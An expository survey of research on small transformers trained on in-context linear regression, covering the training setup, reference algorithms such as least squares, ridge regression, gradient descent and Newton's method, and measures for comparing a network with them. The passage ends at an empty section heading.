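# Transformers trained on in-context linear regression: do they implement known learning algorithms?

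## What does it mean for a transformer to learn regression from its prompt?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Large language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, and they can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", the model tends to continue with "dog". It does this without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

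In-context learning is hard to study in language models. A correct translation may come from a rule that the network extracted from the examples in its prompt, or from the large amount of French in its training text. To remove this ambiguity, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression problems instead of text. Linear regression is the statistical problem of finding the weighted sum that links inputs to outputs. Many later studies have kept this setup, and they mostly dispute whether the trained networks run a method that statisticians already know or something else that gives similar answers.

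### The training setup

To build a training prompt, a program draws a hidden weight vector w with d entries, which defines the task and is shared by every input-output pair in the prompt. It then draws inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each also a list of d numbers, and computes each output as yᵢ = w·xᵢ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. In the standard version, all entries of w and the inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A noisy version adds a random error of variance σ² to each output.

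The network receives the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, followed by one more input without its output. The pairs are called the context, and the last input is called the query. "Weights" can refer either to the network's millions of parameters, which are fixed after training, or to w, the short list of numbers that the network must recover from the prompt.

Training lowers the squared error of the predictions. Garg and colleagues count that error at every prefix of the prompt. The network predicts y₁ from x₁ alone, then y₂ after one example, then y₃ after two, and training minimises the average

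E [ (1/(k+1)) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ ( T(x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) − yᵢ₊₁ )² ],

where T is the transformer and E the average over random prompts. A single network therefore has to handle contexts of every length up to k, including contexts too short to determine w. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, count only the error on the final query, in most experiments after ten examples in ten dimensions. Two papers can thus both report on "transformers trained on linear regression" while having trained them for rather different jobs.

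Both groups generate new tasks for every training step. Garg and colleagues worked in 20 dimensions and used 64 prompts per step for 500,000 steps, so training covered 32 million weight vectors. The trained network's accuracy shows that it extracts the task from the prompt rather than recalling one of these vectors. Garg and colleagues calculated that the best match among the 32 million would still leave an expected error of about 0.2 on a new task, while the network's error with 40 examples was below 0.001.

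So there are two kinds of learning, on different time scales. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, the parameters store a general procedure, and the activations (the intermediate numbers computed during one pass through the network) hold what is specific to the current prompt. If the network forms an estimate of w, it does so in the activations.

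### Inside the transformer

The network that Garg and colleagues trained has 12 layers and about 9.5 million parameters. It processes a sequence of items called tokens. Each input is one token, and its output, padded with zeros to the same length, is the next. Von Oswald and colleagues instead join each pair into a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ) and write the query as (x, 0). A learned linear map turns every token into a longer vector, which has 256 numbers in Garg's network.

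Each layer then adds a correction to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and anything an early layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, another linear map reduces the vector at the query to one number, the prediction.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a key, a value and a third vector, also called a query. To update token t, the layer scores every token up to t by taking the inner product of that token's key with t's query vector. Softmax attention, the standard kind, rescales the scores by a fixed factor, exponentiates them and divides the exponentials by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the values. A causal mask sets the weight on later tokens to zero, so the prediction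 at x₃ cannot draw on y₃. Between attention steps, a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately.

Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Suppose two examples have scores 1 and 0 and values 2 and 3. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and returns 2.27. Because it averages the values, its output always lies between 2 and 3. The linear version returns 1·2 + 0·3 = 2, and a score of −1 would flip a value's sign. Theorists like the linear layer because it uses only sums and products, so its output is a polynomial in the prompt that they can work out exactly. Transformers used in practice have softmax, so a theorem about the linear layer does not automatically apply to them.

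### The reference algorithms

A reference algorithm is a textbook method that researchers compare the trained network to. In the formulas, X is the matrix whose rows are the context's inputs, and y is the vector of its outputs.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) finds the w with the smallest total squared error on the context. With at least d independent examples the answer is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With fewer examples than weights, the problem is underdetermined. Many weight vectors fit every example perfectly, and the inverse in the least-squares formula does not exist. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which software computes with the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse. For noiseless data, this solution is the true w projected onto the directions that the inputs span. It assigns zero weight to every direction about which the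 context contains no information.

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on the size of the weights, which changes the formula to

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

For any positive λ, the inverse exists, and the penalty pulls the estimate toward zero. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm least-squares solution.

Gradient descent (GD) avoids the inverse. It begins with a guess, normally w = 0, and repeats

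w ← w + η Xᵀ(y − Xw),

where η is the step size. (Some papers divide the sum by the number of examples or multiply it by two, which only rescales η.) The first step from zero gives w = ηXᵀy, so the prediction for a query x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x): each label counts in proportion to the inner product between its input and the query. That sum has the same form as linear self-attention, a resemblance on which von Oswald and colleagues built an exact construction. With many steps and a small enough η, gradient descent from zero converges to the least squares solution, the minimum-norm one if there are several. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies each step by a matrix that rescales directions, usually to speed this up.

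The Bayes-optimal predictor is defined by its error rather than by a procedure. It gives the prediction with the lowest expected squared error for the distribution of tasks, inputs and noise, which is the average of y given the query and the context. If the entries of w are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ² and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², this average equals the ridge regression prediction with λ = σ²/τ², so training on squared error favours ridge-like predictions. Without noise, it equals the minimum-norm least squares prediction.

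Unlike the OLS formula, the Bayes-optimal predictor depends on the task distribution. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks whose weight vectors had only three nonzero entries, and it did better than least squares on those tasks. Training minimizes error on the training distribution, so it pushes the transformer toward least squares only when least squares is Bayes-optimal, as it is in the standard noiseless setup.

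Learning regression from the prompt is not trivial for a network with fixed weights, because the prediction is a nonlinear function of the whole prompt even though the rule linking x to y is linear. With one dimension and two examples, least squares computes w = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)/(x₁² + x₂²), which divides by a quantity that differs from prompt to prompt. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) makes the same point for the general case, where the matrix inverse requires division. A finite stack of purely linear attention layers only adds and multiplies, so it can approximate this quotient over some range of prompts but cannot compute it exactly for all of them.

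### One prompt, worked by hand

For example, a two-dimensional prompt might contain the input (1, 0) with output 2, the input (1, 1) with output 3, and the query (1, −1). If the rows of X are the two example inputs and y contains their outputs, then XᵀX has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Xᵀy = (5, 3).

With least squares, fitting the first example requires a first weight of 2, and fitting the second example then requires a second weight of 1. These weights predict 2 − 1 = 1.0 at the query.

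Ridge regression with λ = 1 adds 1 to each diagonal entry of XᵀX, so its weights solve 3w₁ + w₂ = 5 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 3. The solution is (1.4, 0.8), and the prediction for the query is 0.6. These weights fit neither example exactly, giving 1.4 where the context has 2 and 2.2 where it has 3, because the penalty shrinks them.

Starting from zero weights, one gradient step with η = 0.2 gives weights of 0.2·(5, 3) = (1.0, 0.6) and a prediction of 0.4. The errors on the two examples are then 1.0 and 1.4, so the second step adds 0.2·(2.4, 1.4) to the weights. This makes them (1.48, 0.88), and the prediction rises to 0.6.

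| Method | Weights | Prediction at (1, −1) | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.2 | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Two gradient steps, η = 0.2 | (1.48, 0.88) | 0.6 | 2.36 |

Ridge regression and two steps of gradient descent make the same prediction at (1, −1) but different predictions at (1, 1), so a researcher who tried only the first query could not tell them apart. More steps bring gradient descent slowly closer to least squares. Its prediction at (1, −1) is about 0.87 after ten steps and 0.995 after fifty.

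The correct prediction depends on how the data were generated. If the outputs have no noise, the hidden rule must be (2, 1) and the answer is 1.0. If the noise has the same variance as the weights, then λ = σ²/τ² = 1 and the best prediction is 0.6.

After only the first example in the same prompt, the problem is underdetermined, because the weights (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −7) all fit perfectly. The minimum-norm choice is (2, 0), which predicts 2 for the input (1, 1), where the true output is 3. This error is unavoidable. The second weight was as likely to be negative as positive, so zero is the best guess until an example contains information about it.

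### Why use regression at all

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes linear regression as an ideal test bed because it is well understood and has several solution methods. For any prompt, a researcher can compute the best possible answer and the answer of every rival method to machine precision, then compare the network's answer with each, which isn't possible for a task like translating French. The researcher also controls the data completely, and can double the noise or confine the inputs to half of the dimensions without changing anything else.

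It is less certain how much such results reveal about language models. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that in-context learning in language models works through similar mechanisms, but they expect their findings on attention-only networks to explain only a limited part of this complex process.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a trained transformer outputs 1.0 on the prompt above and agrees with least squares on thousands of others. Saying that the network "does least squares" can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

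**The network gives the same predictions as a known algorithm on training-like prompts.** Researchers test this claim by drawing new prompts from the training distribution and measuring the average gap between the network's predictions and the algorithm's. A small average gap doesn't rule out large gaps on prompts that the distribution rarely or never produces.

**The network computes the same function on all prompts.** The least squares formula applies to any inputs, whatever their scale or source. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, adopt two standards from numerical analysis. A numerical algorithm should reach machine precision, meaning errors close to the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic, and its procedure should apply broadly across problem instances. They note that earlier work judged transformers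 by a statistical standard, closeness to the Bayes-optimal predictor on noisy or underdetermined problems, which a network can meet without meeting the numerical standards. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, similarly argue that a network that matches OLS on familiar prompts but breaks down on unfamiliar ones was not implementing OLS.

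That argument is sound for least squares, but it needs care with gradient descent, which can itself fail. In the worked example, gradient descent converges only if the step size η is below about 0.76. Tripling all the inputs lowers that limit to about 0.085, so gradient descent with η fixed at 0.2 diverges. A network that ran gradient descent with that step size would also fail on the tripled inputs. Anyone who claims that a network computes "the same function as gradient descent" therefore has to specify the step size and the number of steps before a failure can count for or against the claim.

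**The network goes through the same internal steps as the algorithm.** Even identical predictions on every prompt would not show this, because different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, elimination, inverting XᵀX, updating the inverse one example at a time, and running gradient descent to convergence can all find the weights (2, 1), but they compute different intermediate quantities.

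Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be analysed: the problem it solves and the ideal solution (the computational level), the representations and procedures that approximate that solution (the algorithmic level), and their physical realisation (the implementation level). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models. Akyürek and colleagues use Marr's terms for their own experiments. They place their comparisons of predictions at the computational level and count only their inspection of the network's activations as evidence about the algorithmic level. The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related distinction, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) summarises. Two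 systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture to do it. By that standard, matching predictions on prompts like those used in training is not enough even for weak equivalence.

Networks that behave the same can easily work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far in a binary string was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of some hidden units with those from a different input, and looked for the smallest set of units whose replacement reliably switched the answer. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

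In regression itself, a transformer's internal steps need not match any standard method, and comparing its final answers with least squares would not show this. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, trained a softmax transformer on noiseless problems with 15 examples in 15 dimensions. They inserted random rotations at every layer to make the computation easier to identify, so the network is not quite a standard one. Its predictions improved with depth, like an iterative solver's, but its errors did not match those of gradient descent or conjugate gradients, a faster classical method. The layers were recombining the examples into new ones that have the same solution w but are numerically easier to solve. The median condition number, a common measure of this difficulty that equals 1 for the easiest problems, fell from roughly 3,000 to below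 10 at the best layer. When the researchers replaced each layer's learned matrices with a simplified version containing two numbers, the predictions stayed close to the original network's, with an R² above 0.98.

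## How is agreement with a known algorithm measured?

Researchers have used six main measures to compare a trained transformer with a reference algorithm. Most compare predictions or the weight vectors that the predictions imply, and one compares the transformer's parameters with those of a hand-built network. The same transformer can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Error curves

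Garg and colleagues plotted each method's average squared error against the number of examples in the context. For a method A, the curve shows

error(A) = E (A(D)(x) − y)² / d,

where D is the context, A(D)(x) is the prediction for the query x, and y is the true output. The comparison needs only predictions and true outputs. Garg and colleagues also plotted two cruder methods, nearest neighbours and an average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. Both had much larger errors, so the task was not so easy that any method would have done well.

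Two methods can have equal errors and still make different predictions. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the inputs are independent with variance 1. If one method estimates the weights as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), both have an expected squared error of 1, but the expected squared gap between their predictions is 2. In general, if two methods have the same expected squared error e and their errors have correlation ρ, the expected squared gap is 2e(1 − ρ), which ranges from 0 to 4e. Equal error curves therefore guarantee similar predictions only where the errors are small.

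There is one helpful exception. If the reference algorithm is the Bayes-optimal predictor B, its error is uncorrelated with anything that a network can compute from the prompt, since otherwise that correlation could be used to improve B. The cross term then vanishes, and for a transformer T

E (T − y)² = E (B − y)² + E (T − B)².

The network's excess error equals its average squared gap from the optimal prediction. Least squares is Bayes-optimal in the standard noiseless setup, so error curves measure agreement with least squares there. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, least squares has zero error and Garg's network had an error of 0.02, so the average squared gap between their predictions is also 0.02. Error curves do not measure agreement with suboptimal algorithms, such as one step of gradient descent, in this way.

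### Squared prediction difference

Akyürek and colleagues compare the predictions directly. Their squared prediction difference is

SPD(A₁, A₂) = E (A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))²,

averaged over contexts D and new queries x′. The true output does not appear in the formula, so SPD also works where both methods are wrong, and it requires nothing more than running both on the same prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues report a close relative, the size of the gap without squaring, averaged over 10,000 tasks.

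An SPD value holds only for the distribution of contexts and queries used to measure it. For example, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trained its network with the least squares prediction itself as the target, so training directly reduced the gap to least squares. But the queries in the experiments came from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the paper leaves other queries to future work.

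### Implied weights

The implicit linear weight difference (ILWD), also from Akyürek and colleagues, compares weight vectors. A transformer does not output a weight vector, so the researcher has to infer one. For a fixed context, they feed the network many different queries x′ᵢ, record its predictions ŷᵢ, and fit a linear model to them:

ŵ = the w that minimises Σ (ŷᵢ − w·x′ᵢ)².

They do the same for the other method, or use its weights directly if it has any, and compute

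ILWD(A₁, A₂) = E ‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖².

This takes at least d queries for every context, and in practice many more.

For linear predictors, SPD and ILWD are closely related. Fix a context, and let Δw be the difference between the two weight vectors. The gap between the predictions at x is Δw·x, and its square is Δwᵀ(xxᵀ)Δw. Only x is still random, so averaging over queries gives

SPD = ΔwᵀΣΔw, with Σ = E[xxᵀ], while ILWD = ΔwᵀΔw.

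Both are averages of these expressions over many contexts. The two are equal if Σ is the identity matrix, as it is for standard Gaussian inputs. Otherwise, SPD weights each direction by how much the queries vary along it.

Suppose Δw = (0, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), so the second coordinate of a query is typically about 0.1 in size. Then SPD = 0²·1 + 1²·0.01 = 0.01, which looks like good agreement, but ILWD = 1. With the same contexts but isotropic queries, which vary equally in all directions, SPD rises a hundredfold to 1, although neither predictor has changed. Training on the original inputs would do little to remove such a difference in weights, since an error of 1 in the second weight adds only 0.01 to the loss.

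The same formula matters when comparing numbers across papers. Von Oswald and colleagues draw each input coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives it a variance of 1/3, so in their setup the SPD between two linear predictors is a third of the ILWD between them.

ILWD can also miss disagreement, because it compares only the closest linear approximations. In one dimension with standard Gaussian queries, the best linear fit to x³ is 3x, so between a network that outputs x³ and a method that outputs 3x, ILWD is 0 but SPD is 6. When queries are isotropic and numerous enough for an accurate fit, SPD minus ILWD is exactly the part of the disagreement that no linear model can capture. The two measures are therefore useful together, and Akyürek and colleagues find that both are small between their large transformer and least squares.

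### Gradients at the query

The derivative of w·x with respect to x is w. Since a transformer is differentiable, a researcher can obtain its implied weights at a given query by computing this derivative, without fitting anything. Two such gradients g₁ and g₂ can then be compared by their cosine similarity or their L2 distance:

cosine = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖‖g₂‖), distance = ‖g₁ − g₂‖.

Garg and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the network's gradient and the true weights w on 1,280 random prompts, and also compared the gradient with the minimum-norm least squares weights. Von Oswald and colleagues used both cosine similarity and distance to compare the network with one step of gradient descent rather than with the true weights.

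The cosine does not depend on the length of the vectors, which is a serious weakness when the candidates differ mainly in how much they shrink the weights. The two-example prompt from the previous section shows this:

| Method | Weights | Cosine with least squares | Distance from least squares | Prediction at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.998 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
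| One gradient step, η = 0.2 | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.997 | 1.08 | 0.4 |

A cosine of 0.997 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but the prediction is off by more than half.

Neither version detects a constant offset, since w·x and w·x + 5 have the same gradient everywhere. Plotting the network's output over a range of queries reveals the offset. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* plotted the output alongside the least squares line for contexts of 50 examples. One component of the output had the same slope as the least squares line but was slightly too high or too low, and the remaining components corrected this offset.

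A gradient also describes the network only near one query. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that if the network is nonlinear in the query, the prediction and its gradient are only the first two terms of a Taylor expansion. Garg and colleagues therefore also plotted predictions as the query moved away from the origin in a random direction, but they show this for only three prompts.

### Averaging trained and hand-built weights

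Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that networks with matching predictions and gradients could still use different algorithms. Their next test looks at the parameters. They averaged the parameters θ_GD of their hand-built layer, which performs exactly one step of gradient descent, with the trained parameters θ,

θ_avg = (θ + θ_GD)/2,

and checked whether the averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals.

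Averaging the parameters of two good networks usually gives a bad one. For example, a tiny network that computes a·b·x outputs x when (a, b) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but the average of those settings, (0, 0), always outputs 0. So if the loss doesn't rise at the midpoint between two sets of parameters, they are probably versions of the same solution.

The example also shows why the test needs a correction first. The output of a linear self-attention layer depends on its weights only through two matrix products, one of the key and query matrices and one of the value matrix and the layer's output projection. Multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore divide the trained key-query product by β, the mean of its diagonal, and multiply the other product by β before averaging.

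The test requires a hand-built network with the same architecture, so it is limited to simple cases. It worked for a single layer. For five layers with separate parameters, the loss still rose after the same correction, even though the predictions closely matched a variant of gradient descent. Rescalings in one layer can compensate for those in another, so a failed test may only mean that the researchers have not found the right correction, which makes it much weaker evidence than a successful one.

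### Matching layers to steps

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, asked whether a network's successive layers resemble the successive steps of an iterative algorithm. They froze a trained 12-layer network and trained a new linear readout for each layer, which gave them twelve predictions for every query. (A readout may extract information that the later layers never use, so these are not necessarily predictions that the network forms on its way to the answer.)

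To compare a layer with an algorithm, they collect the errors that a method A makes on one sequence after 1, 2, …, n examples into a vector e_A. Their similarity of errors is the average cosine between two such vectors:

SimE(A, B) = E [ e_A·e_B / (‖e_A‖‖e_B‖) ].

A second version uses the cosine between implied weights, averaged over context lengths. For each layer ℓ, they then find the number of steps k at which the algorithm is most similar to it:

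k*(ℓ) = the k that maximises Sim(layer ℓ, algorithm after k steps).

If k* grows in a straight line with ℓ, the network and the algorithm converge at the same rate.

Their main candidates were gradient descent and iterative Newton's method. The latter builds up an approximation M to the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM,

and predicts with the weights MXᵀy. Each iteration squares the remaining error, because I − MS becomes (I − MS)². If M starts at ηI, it follows that k Newton iterations produce exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent from zero. With η = 0.2 in the two-example prompt, the starting M gives the weights (1.0, 0.6), which is one gradient step, and the first Newton iteration gives (1.48, 0.88), which is two. Ten iterations would equal 1,024 gradient steps. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S instead, so the match is not exact in their experiments,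 but the example shows why they rely on step counts. The two methods can pass through the same predictions and differ only in speed. Across the network's middle layers, the best-matching number of Newton iterations grew linearly, while the number of gradient steps grew exponentially.

The similarity scores are harder to interpret. At the first layer, the cosine similarity between the network's errors and those of one gradient step was 0.95, but the cosine similarity between their implied weights was only 0.07. This is probably because a method that predicts almost zero has an error of almost −y whatever its weights are, so any two such methods will have similar errors.

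At the transformer's last layer, nearly every candidate algorithm agrees closely with it. The highest cosine similarity between the transformer's errors and the algorithm's was 0.994 for both Newton's method and conjugate gradients, and 0.987 for gradient descent. These methods all converge to least squares, which makes no errors on noiseless data once the context has as many independent examples as the inputs have dimensions. In Fu's setup, with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples, the error vector of least squares is zero after its first 19 entries. The cosine with a converged method therefore depends only on short contexts, where much of the error is unavoidable and shared by all sensible methods.

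Even a clear linear trend identifies only a rate of convergence, not a particular algorithm. Fu and colleagues found a similar trend for BFGS, which approximates the second-derivative information that Newton's method uses. They claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers another explanation for the resemblance to Newton's method. As Fu and colleagues describe it, a variant of gradient descent can approximate the inverse implicitly and converge just as fast.

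### Choosing data on which the candidates differ

Measures of agreement cannot distinguish between algorithms that give the same answer. For example, on noiseless data with at least d linearly independent examples, least squares, converged gradient descent and converged Newton's method all recover the true weight vector w. A network that matches one of them on such data therefore matches all three, so the match shows that the network can solve the problem but not which algorithm it uses.

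Researchers must also decide how close a match has to be. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. The transformers' mean squared error stopped improving at around 10⁻⁸, whereas the error from gradient descent fell to around 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Both errors would look like zero on an ordinary plot. Liu and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the transformers are not running a standard numerical algorithm.

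Researchers can make the candidates differ in three ways, each of which separates different methods:

- **Few steps.** Gradient descent and Newton's method differ from least squares before they converge.
- **Noise.** A well-trained network should move away from least squares and toward ridge regression, while converged gradient descent still gives the least squares answer.
- **Underdetermined contexts.** The choice among the many perfect fits is revealing. If the only example is the input (1, 0) with output 2, gradient descent that starts from (0, 1) instead of zero converges to (2, 1) and not to the minimum-norm weights (2, 0).

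Converged gradient descent from zero agrees with minimum-norm least squares even in an underdetermined context. Only its intermediate steps can tell them apart.

The list of candidate algorithms also matters, because one of them will always be closest to the network, even if the match is poor. If least squares, ridge regression and one gradient step predict 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, a network that predicts −2 is closest to the gradient step, but this doesn't show that it performs one. In a milder case, Akyürek and colleagues found that one gradient step was the best match for one-layer transformers among their candidates, but they note that the match was not good in absolute terms. A ranking of candidates should therefore include the gap between the network's predictions and those of the closest candidate, along with the gaps between the candidates themselves for comparison.

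### Scale and rare failures

Whether a gap is small depends on the size of the outputs. If the d entries of w and of x are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (w·x)² is d. A method that always predicts zero therefore has an average squared error of 20 in 20 dimensions and 8 in 8 dimensions. Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues divide the squared error by d, so this method scores 1 in any dimension. Garg's network has an error of 0.02 at 20 examples in 20 dimensions, which corresponds to a squared error of 0.4, or a typical miss of about 0.6 on outputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

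Dividing by d is only right for inputs with variance 1. With von Oswald's uniform inputs, the average squared output is d/3, so dividing by the average squared output is safer. Neither normalisation makes errors easier to detect in directions where the inputs vary little. In the example with Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the average squared output is 1.01, so a method that gets the second weight completely wrong still has a normalised SPD of about 1%.

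All of these measures are also averages, which can hide rare but large gaps. An SPD of 0.01 could mean that the two methods differ by 0.1 on every prompt, or that they agree perfectly on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 and differ by 10 on the last. A test on 1,280 prompts, the number that Garg and colleagues used, would have an 88% chance of missing a failure that rare. With 10,000 prompts, the chance is still 37%. Confidence intervals do not solve this problem if they come from resampling the same prompts, as Garg's do, because resampling cannot produce a failure that the sample does not contain.

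Reporting the largest gap or the 99th percentile alongside the mean would help reveal failures that the test distribution sometimes produces. To find failures that it almost never produces, researchers have to construct prompts deliberately, for instance by rescaling the inputs, or by rotating them all together, which should leave the least squares prediction unchanged.

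## Which algorithms do trained transformers match on familiar data?

On noiseless prompts like those from training, large transformers make nearly the same predictions as least squares. When the training data contain noise, their predictions are closest to those of ridge regression. Both results follow from the training objective, so they are weaker evidence about how the network computes its predictions than they seem.

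### Noiseless data

In 20 dimensions, minimum-norm least squares has an expected normalised error of 1 − k/20 after k noiseless examples, because k random inputs span only k of the 20 directions. The error reaches 0 at 20 examples and stays there. The 12-layer network that Garg and colleagues trained stayed close to these values, with an error of 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. At 40 examples, its predictions were typically off by about 0.11, on outputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

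For a fixed context, the network's prediction also changed with the query in the right way. Its gradient at the query pointed almost exactly along the projection of w onto the span of the context inputs, for every context length. When Garg and colleagues moved the query away from the origin in a random direction, the predictions followed the line given by w with 20 or 40 examples, and the line given by its projection with 10. This held as long as the query was not much longer than a typical training input.

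Training used a curriculum that began with inputs in five dimensions and 11 pairs per prompt, then added one dimension and two pairs every 2,000 steps. In 50 dimensions, the loss barely fell without this schedule. In 20 dimensions, the network learned more slowly without it but ended up about as accurate, so the curriculum does not explain the agreement with least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers' predictions and implied weights with those of known algorithms on eight-dimensional problems. They searched over depth, width and number of attention heads, and kept the network with the lowest validation loss, which had 16 layers. For almost any number of examples, its normalised differences from least squares in predictions (SPD) and implied weights (ILWD) were below 0.01. Nearest neighbours, one gradient step, a single pass of gradient descent through the examples and ridge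 regression with a nonzero penalty all matched the network less closely.

This test is more informative when the context has fewer than eight examples, because many weight vectors then fit the examples perfectly. The network's predictions matched those of the smallest such vector, although nothing in the prompt indicates that the weights should be small. The network must have learned this bias in training, where the weight vectors were drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero.

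### Could the network have memorised its tasks?

A network could also achieve low errors by storing its training tasks and retrieving the one that best fits the prompt. Whole prompts almost never repeat, since the inputs of a 40-example prompt alone contain 800 random numbers, so the network would have to store weight vectors. But Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest of the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the network's error at 40 examples. (Storing the vectors would also take 640 million numbers, and the network has 9.5 million parameters.)

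They then trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, few enough to store in its parameters. Choosing the best of these vectors for a new task would leave an error of about 0.5, but the network was almost as accurate on new tasks as the original one.

The calculation assumes that the network retrieves a single vector. The network could do much better by mixing stored vectors, since 20 linearly independent ones can be combined into any w. But finding the right mixture from the prompt is itself a regression problem, so the argument shows that the network solves for w, but not how.

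### Noisy data

On noiseless data, least squares is also the Bayes-optimal predictor, so a network that matches one matches both. To distinguish them, Akyürek and colleagues added noise of variance σ² to the training outputs and drew the weights with variance τ². They tried different values of both and compared the network with ridge regression at several penalties λ, averaging the squared prediction difference (SPD) over underdetermined contexts. The best-fitting λ rose with the noise and in every setting was σ²/τ², the penalty that minimises the expected error.

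The prompts don't include the values of σ² or τ². Their ratio is a property of the training distribution, and training on squared error is enough to encode it in the network's parameters.

### Why a good learner has to match ridge regression

The Bayes-optimal prediction, or posterior mean, is the average output over all the tasks and noise values that could have produced the prompt, weighted by their probability given the prompt. A network's excess error is its average squared difference from this prediction, so training on squared error pushes the network towards it.

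For Gaussian tasks and noise, Bayes' rule gives the posterior mean explicitly. The probability density of w given the context is proportional to the prior density of w times the probability density of the observed outputs:

exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²) · exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² gives

‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²,

which is the quantity that ridge regression minimises when λ = σ²/τ². Because this expression is quadratic in w, the distribution of w given the context is Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian is at its peak. The posterior mean of w is therefore the ridge solution. The noise in the query's output averages to zero, so the posterior mean of the output is the ridge prediction.

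A one-dimensional case shows why the estimate shrinks. Suppose the only example has input 1 and output 2, and σ² = τ² = 1. The output is the sum of the weight and the noise, which have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of it. The best estimate of the weight is therefore 1, which matches the ridge formula's 2/(1 + 1). As the noise variance goes to zero, so does λ, so the noiseless result is a limiting case of the noisy one.

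Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error of any model, whatever its architecture, into the sum of two parts. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the posterior mean, and the posterior variance is the error of the posterior mean itself. More training can reduce only the Bayes gap, while the posterior variance falls only when the context contains more examples.

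So any learner with a low enough error on this distribution must agree with ridge regression. Let δ be the root-mean-square gap between the predictions of ridge regression with the right penalty and with some wrong penalty. If the network's excess error is below δ²/4, its predictions are within δ/2 of those made with the right penalty and, by the triangle inequality, more than δ/2 from those made with the wrong one. A comparison of the two will therefore always show that the network is closer to ridge regression with the right penalty. A recurrent network or an enormous lookup table would pass the same test if it were equally accurate.

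The results of Akyürek and colleagues are still evidence that training succeeded, since it could have stalled far from the optimum. They don't show that the network inverts a matrix or follows any other textbook procedure. Choosing the network by validation loss also favours agreement with least squares on noiseless data, where a lower loss means a smaller gap between the two sets of predictions.

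*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* constructs a transformer by hand that outputs the least squares estimate, and then trains one. The trained network had a low test error but appeared to use an additional mechanism to improve the fit. The paper concludes that the same small architecture may support different types of solver.

### Other task distributions

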